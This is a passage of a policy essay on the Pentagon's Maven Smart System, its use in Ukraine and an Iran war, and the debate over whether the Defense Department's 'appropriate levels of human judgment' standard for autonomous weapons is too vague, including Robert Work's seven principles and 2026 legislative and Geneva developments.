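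The project also tested the Pentagon's new relationship with Silicon Valley. Google employees protested in 2018 when they learned of their company's involvement, and Google let its contract run out the following year. Cukor turned to Palantir, which built the platform now called Maven Smart System. It combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one digital map, where officers can select targets. RAND's favourable verdict on cooperation with technology companies holds up, but the cooperation was difficult, and Palantir, which benefited most, had already worked with the military for years.

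Maven became important after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians, calling them "points of interest" to avoid appearing to fight Russia directly. On some days the corps passed on 70, and its record was 267. Kraus reports that all the US armed services now use Maven, as do the commands responsible for Europe, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific, and that NATO bought its own version in 2025.

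Maven's use continued to grow in 2026. In September, Harper (2026) cited a Pentagon official's figure of more than 100,000 users in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The department's AI chief said the same month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

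The war with Iran was Maven's largest test so far. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That averages at least 342 a day, which fits the CSIS estimate, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day.

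It is harder to say how much of this was due to Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, told reporters that it was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. The two comparisons are difficult to reconcile unless they measure different things. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

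The number of targets is also not evidence that they were the right ones. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the first day's strikes hit a school whose building was once part of a military complex. The White House said every target in its count was a legitimate military target, while critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths. Faster targeting may have made such mistakes more likely by leaving officers less time to check each target, but the public evidence does not show what caused them.

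Work deserves part of the credit for Maven. He approved it and insisted on getting it to troops quickly, when most of the Pentagon's AI projects were, in Grant's words, "hobby projects". Harris told Gentile and colleagues that the one panel meeting chaired by Shanahan was about Maven, and that it led to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. But if Maven had ended when Work left, people would remember it as a failed trial in Somalia, and the system that officers used in Iran owes at least as much to Cukor, Palantir and the war in Ukraine.

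### Drones and the larger aim

Work's plans for autonomous machines have progressed more slowly. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson said that engineers had retrained Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese destroyers from a drone, and that the algorithms sometimes could. But putting the software on many different kinds of drone proved difficult, algorithms arrived late, and some manufacturers preferred their own. Manson concluded that automatic target recognition on these drones had not yet succeeded. Finding a tank in a satellite image for a human analyst is much easier than identifying a ship from a small aircraft that an enemy may be jamming.

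The kinds of projects in the Third Offset have grown from a small part of the Pentagon's budget to a major one. In 2016 the department planned to spend $18 billion on the whole Third Offset over five years. According to Kraus, its 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The 2016 and 2027 categories are not the same, and Congress may not approve the full request.

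On 30 September 2026, Hegseth also proposed a new command to bring the military's drone programmes together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth needs Congress to authorise it, although according to the memo he could delegate some existing powers if legislation does not arrive. He named the project after Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army used the longbow to defeat the French in 1415, a story similar to the one Work had told about the Cold War.

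The cheap drones proposed in the memo are meant to help the United States in "winning the cost exchange", which is close to the economic argument that Haddick and Hasik could not find in Work's speeches. The idea that technology can make up for numbers has lasted, though Ukraine's example probably did more than the Third Offset to persuade the Pentagon to buy cheap drones. The department's drone efforts were still scattered more than nine years after Work left, and the need for a new command also shows how little his campaign had done to overcome the obstacles inside the department.

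None of this shows that the United States has regained its edge. In December 2017 David Ochmanek, who ran war games at RAND, told senators that American forces lacked what they needed to beat China or Russia and that "the gap is widening". No comparable public assessment shows that the gap has since closed. Maven's record in Iran doesn't show this either, because Iran cannot threaten American bases, ships and satellites on the scale that China can. Work mainly wanted a battle network that would keep functioning under that kind of attack. Speaking to Manea in October 2025, Bajraktari still listed a working network connecting all the services as the highest priority for the next offset.

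## Is "appropriate levels of human judgment" too vague a standard?

Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), while holding the post that Work took up eighteen months later. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Work came to agree with critics that the guidance was too general, and in 2021 he proposed seven principles to supplement it.

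### How the directive works

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original policy, explained the current version section by section in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews. Before formal development begins, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that the developers have planned realistic tests. Before the weapon enters service, the heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman examine the test results, the training and the legal review.

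Many weapons are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, a power Work held from 2014 to 2017. He may never have needed to use it. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that co-founded the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review.

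The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change and revised it in January 2023, keeping the key phrase. One official told the Department of Defense's news service that the revision was "a clarification, not a major change". Some of the new wording is stricter, since designers now have to respect the commander's intended area as well as the intended time, and a substantially modified weapon needs fresh approval. The wording on testing is looser. Tests must now give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, whereas the 2012 version required them to "ensure" it.

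On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, and the public debate is still about the 2023 text.

### "Appropriate" and "meaningful"

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic jointly reviewed the 2023 revision of the directive and objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is. Human Rights Watch added that it is unclear who decides.

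Critics who say the directive doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate are only partly right, because it names the officials who must approve a new autonomous weapon. Their complaint is stronger for weapons exempt from that review. They are right that the level of judgment itself is left vague. A vague term can gain a definite meaning through use, as "reasonable care" has through centuries of published court decisions, but the Pentagon does not publish its reviews. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been reviewed, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

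The campaigners' standard is "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from doing wrong. But "meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", and supporters of the standard disagree about whether a person must be able to stop the weapon at every step of an attack.

The two sides disagree more about what to forbid. The campaigners want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. The ban on targeting people would be fairly easy to apply, since it doesn't depend on what "meaningful" means. The Pentagon would allow an autonomous weapon that targets people after senior review, or without that review if the deputy secretary granted a waiver.

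American officials had already defended their wording at UN talks in Geneva, in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). They called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. Like Work, they thought that less human involvement could be better in missile defence. They also distinguished judgment from control, arguing that an operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves its suggestions by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". A pilot may also be safer with less control. The Air Force has software that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

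These are good arguments against setting one fixed level for every weapon, but not against the Pentagon publishing different levels for different kinds of weapon, with examples. The officials answered that technology would soon make any detailed standard obsolete. That is a reason to revise a standard often, which Trump's memorandum now requires.

### The 2019 dispute over a ban

At an AI conference in August 2019, Work attacked the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking a treaty. According to Breaking Defense, he said the campaign was defining a weapon that chose its own targets without human direction or supervision. "The weapon doesn't exist!" he said. He said it might not be feasible, and he saw no evidence that a Western army would use it. He argued that the proposed ban was so broad that it would stop the military from using AI to help analysts, artillery crews and pilots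 hit the right targets. He said the campaign was therefore willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian deaths "on the off chance" that the weapon would one day exist, and he called this unethical and immoral.

Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that Work had misunderstood its aim, which was a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. She accepted that the weapons did not exist yet and said the campaign wanted to ban them in advance. She thought American policy commitments were not enough because only new international law could deal with the moral, legal and security problems. Trump's memorandum has since supported part of her case by showing that a president can order a new version of a directive within three months. A treaty is harder to undo, although governments can break or leave it.

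Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports a ban but was not a member of the campaign, worried instead about cheap swarming drones that terrorists or brutal governments could use for mass killing. He conceded that this objection does not apply to undersea weapons or fighter aircraft. He also thought it unreasonable to call people immoral for estimating the risks differently from Work. He thought Work should instead propose treaty language that would allow the uses Work considered beneficial while preventing weapons of mass destruction.

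Work's accusation depends on how broad the ban would be. The ban Wareham described would not obviously forbid software that helps a pilot identify a target, if the pilot makes the decision. But because nobody had settled what "meaningful" required, Work had some reason to fear a broad interpretation.

His claim that lives were at stake is plausible but lacks direct evidence. He later cited an analysis in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and humans made most of the mistakes. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but his examples of where AI could help with identification were air defence and air combat, which are different problems from telling a farmer from a fighter on the ground.

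The claim that the weapon did not exist was true only on a narrow definition. In 2021, Work himself classed a Tomahawk anti-ship missile from the early 1980s as an autonomous weapon. The missile flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it did not find the ship there, searched the area with radar. Nobody ever fired it in combat. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten drones had killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. The drones' Ukrainian manufacturer said AI had identified the targets within a selected area. People still chose the area and launched the drones, so Work could say that these weapons were not independent of human direction, but they fit the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

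### Work's seven principles

Work gave his most detailed answer in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He conceded there that existing policies "are not specific enough" and that the directive has little to say about how a human decision to use a weapon connects to what the weapon then does. His principles were meant for combat:

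1. **A responsible chain of command must oversee every use.** Commanders set the objectives, rules and limits. An investigator could check this from orders and records.
2. **Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone.** This includes the decision to switch on an autonomous weapon. An investigator could check who made it.
3. **People cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.** They must make the legal decisions, such as whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The principle assigns blame, so the test of it is whether anyone answers for a mistake.
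4. **Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must have "sufficient information".** That covers its expected performance, the target, the surroundings and any civilians nearby. Training records would provide some evidence, but Work did not define "sufficient".
5. **Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may finish it alone.** It must stay within authorised limits, including limits of time and space. Inspectors could check a recorded limit, but Work set no maximum.
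6. **The weapon's choice of target must be "tied directly" to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.** If it is, the standard of appropriate human judgment is met. Work did not explain how direct the tie must be.
7. **Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving.** They must also investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants. This is the easiest principle to check, at least if the military publishes its findings.

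The sixth principle matters most because it is Work's definition of the disputed phrase. He wanted to avoid a general rule requiring a person to approve each step ("in the loop") or to watch and be able to abort ("on the loop"). His example was an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so individual approval would take 40 operators. He pointed out that nobody demands such approval for unguided bombs, and he feared that commanders would go back to using them under such a rule.

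The example is convincing for an attack that lasts seconds on vehicles an operator has already chosen as a group, but much less so for a weapon that searches for a long time. Work described a small missile of this kind, developed in the 1990s, that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. Work cited the decision as proof of American caution. Yet a commander who deliberately sent that missile on a lawful attack would apparently have met Work's sixth principle, so the caution he praised must come from the other principles, the law of war or the good sense of whoever is in charge.

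The paper partly met Russell's request for a counterproposal, since Work hoped his principles would lead to international norms. But the principles are not treaty language, and they do not limit how many small autonomous weapons a country may own. Work also left out the restriction he stated in Brussels in 2016, when he ruled out a weapon that selects which person in a group to shoot.

### Three cases

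**An operator picks each target.** A soldier identifies a tank and fires a missile that guides itself to it. The missile is semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no senior review. If the soldier knows enough about the target and the missile, its use should also satisfy Work's principles and most interpretations of meaningful human control. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, describes Ukrainian weapons that can finish an attack alone if jamming cuts off contact in the last kilometre. A drone like this is still semi-autonomous if it continues towards the tank its operator chose, but not if it can pick a different tank from its library of permitted targets.

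**An operator accepts software suggestions within seconds.** An officer who used Maven described the process as "Accept. Accept. Accept." At ten seconds per target, one person could approve 360 an hour. Because a person formally selects every target, the weapons that carry out the strikes may still count as semi-autonomous and so can avoid senior review. But by the account American officials gave in 2018, someone who approves by reflex is exercising almost no judgment. That person would also fail Human Rights Watch's test, which includes mental judgment, and probably Work's requirements for a deliberate decision and sufficient information. All three standards rule out this extreme case, but the charge of vagueness is strongest here because none of them sets a minimum time or lists what the officer must check. The charge applies to the campaigners' standard as much as to the Pentagon's.

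**A commander sets an area and a time, and the weapon chooses within them.** The 2023 directive defines which targets count as selected by a person, and Scharre considered this definition its most important clarification. A particular formation of enemy tanks can count, but "any tank of this model" cannot. A weapon sent to find any such tank is therefore autonomous and normally needs both senior reviews. American officials argued in 2018 that if the whole area is a legitimate target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, using the weapon is like firing artillery at it. That comparison is fair for a headquarters but works less well for a road that a bus may enter after the launch.

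Work would accept the attack if the commander's decision was deliberate and lawful. The campaigners would ban the weapon if it targeted people, and those who insist on being able to intervene would reject it whenever it was out of contact. The drones near Bakhmut would be illegal under the treaty Human Rights Watch wants, but the Pentagon could approve a similar weapon. The disagreement in this case is about what to permit, and a better definition of "appropriate" would not remove it.

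### Washington and Geneva in 2026

These distinctions began to matter commercially early in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that he had no problem with Anthropic's position, but that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. The directive does not use the term as a category. A company that refuses to support such weapons could mean every weapon in the third case above, or only weapons without any human direction, which Work had said did not exist.

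In June, Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the human role. By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it failed. It would also require the military to keep records of how the weapon selected targets, and would set up a central register of failures and near misses.

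Inspectors could check most of these requirements, so the draft answers the vagueness objection more directly than anything Work or the Pentagon has offered. The draft also conflicts with Work's sixth principle. Read literally, a duty to allow intervention could rule out the 40 munitions that attack within seconds, or a drone that keeps going when the enemy jams its link. The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office, which has already lost much of its staff, judge whether weapons work realistically.

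In October, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, criticised the draft in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They objected to dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation" and argued that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that lawmakers should ask how much discretion a weapon has in choosing and attacking targets. They also said that software which recommends targets, such as Maven, is not a weapon system, because people decide what to do with its recommendations before anyone fires. Horowitz is defending a policy he helped to shape. He ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision, and told Breaking Defense at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

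Horowitz and Kahn are right that a yes-or-no label hides important differences. But if autonomy comes in degrees, people who use these weapons need to know what each degree requires of them, and "appropriate" does not specify this. Excluding target-recommending software also leaves the "Accept. Accept. Accept." problem outside the directive's reviews. CSIS instead recommends treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring the officer's ten seconds within the rules, though it might also require senior officials to review a great deal of ordinary military software. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) takes a more moderate position and calls for updating the existing definitions.

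Diplomats in Geneva have had the same trouble. Horowitz and Kahn note that after a decade of work, negotiators had only recently agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons and still had no definition. Shortly before governments met there in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, Castellanos-Jankiewicz urged them to act decisively. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States had long argued for voluntary commitments instead of new international law, but its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. The International Human Rights Clinic noted in 2023 that Russia had also resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty. It is still unclear whether international rules on these weapons will be law, as Wareham demanded in 2019, or more commitments that each country can interpret for itself.
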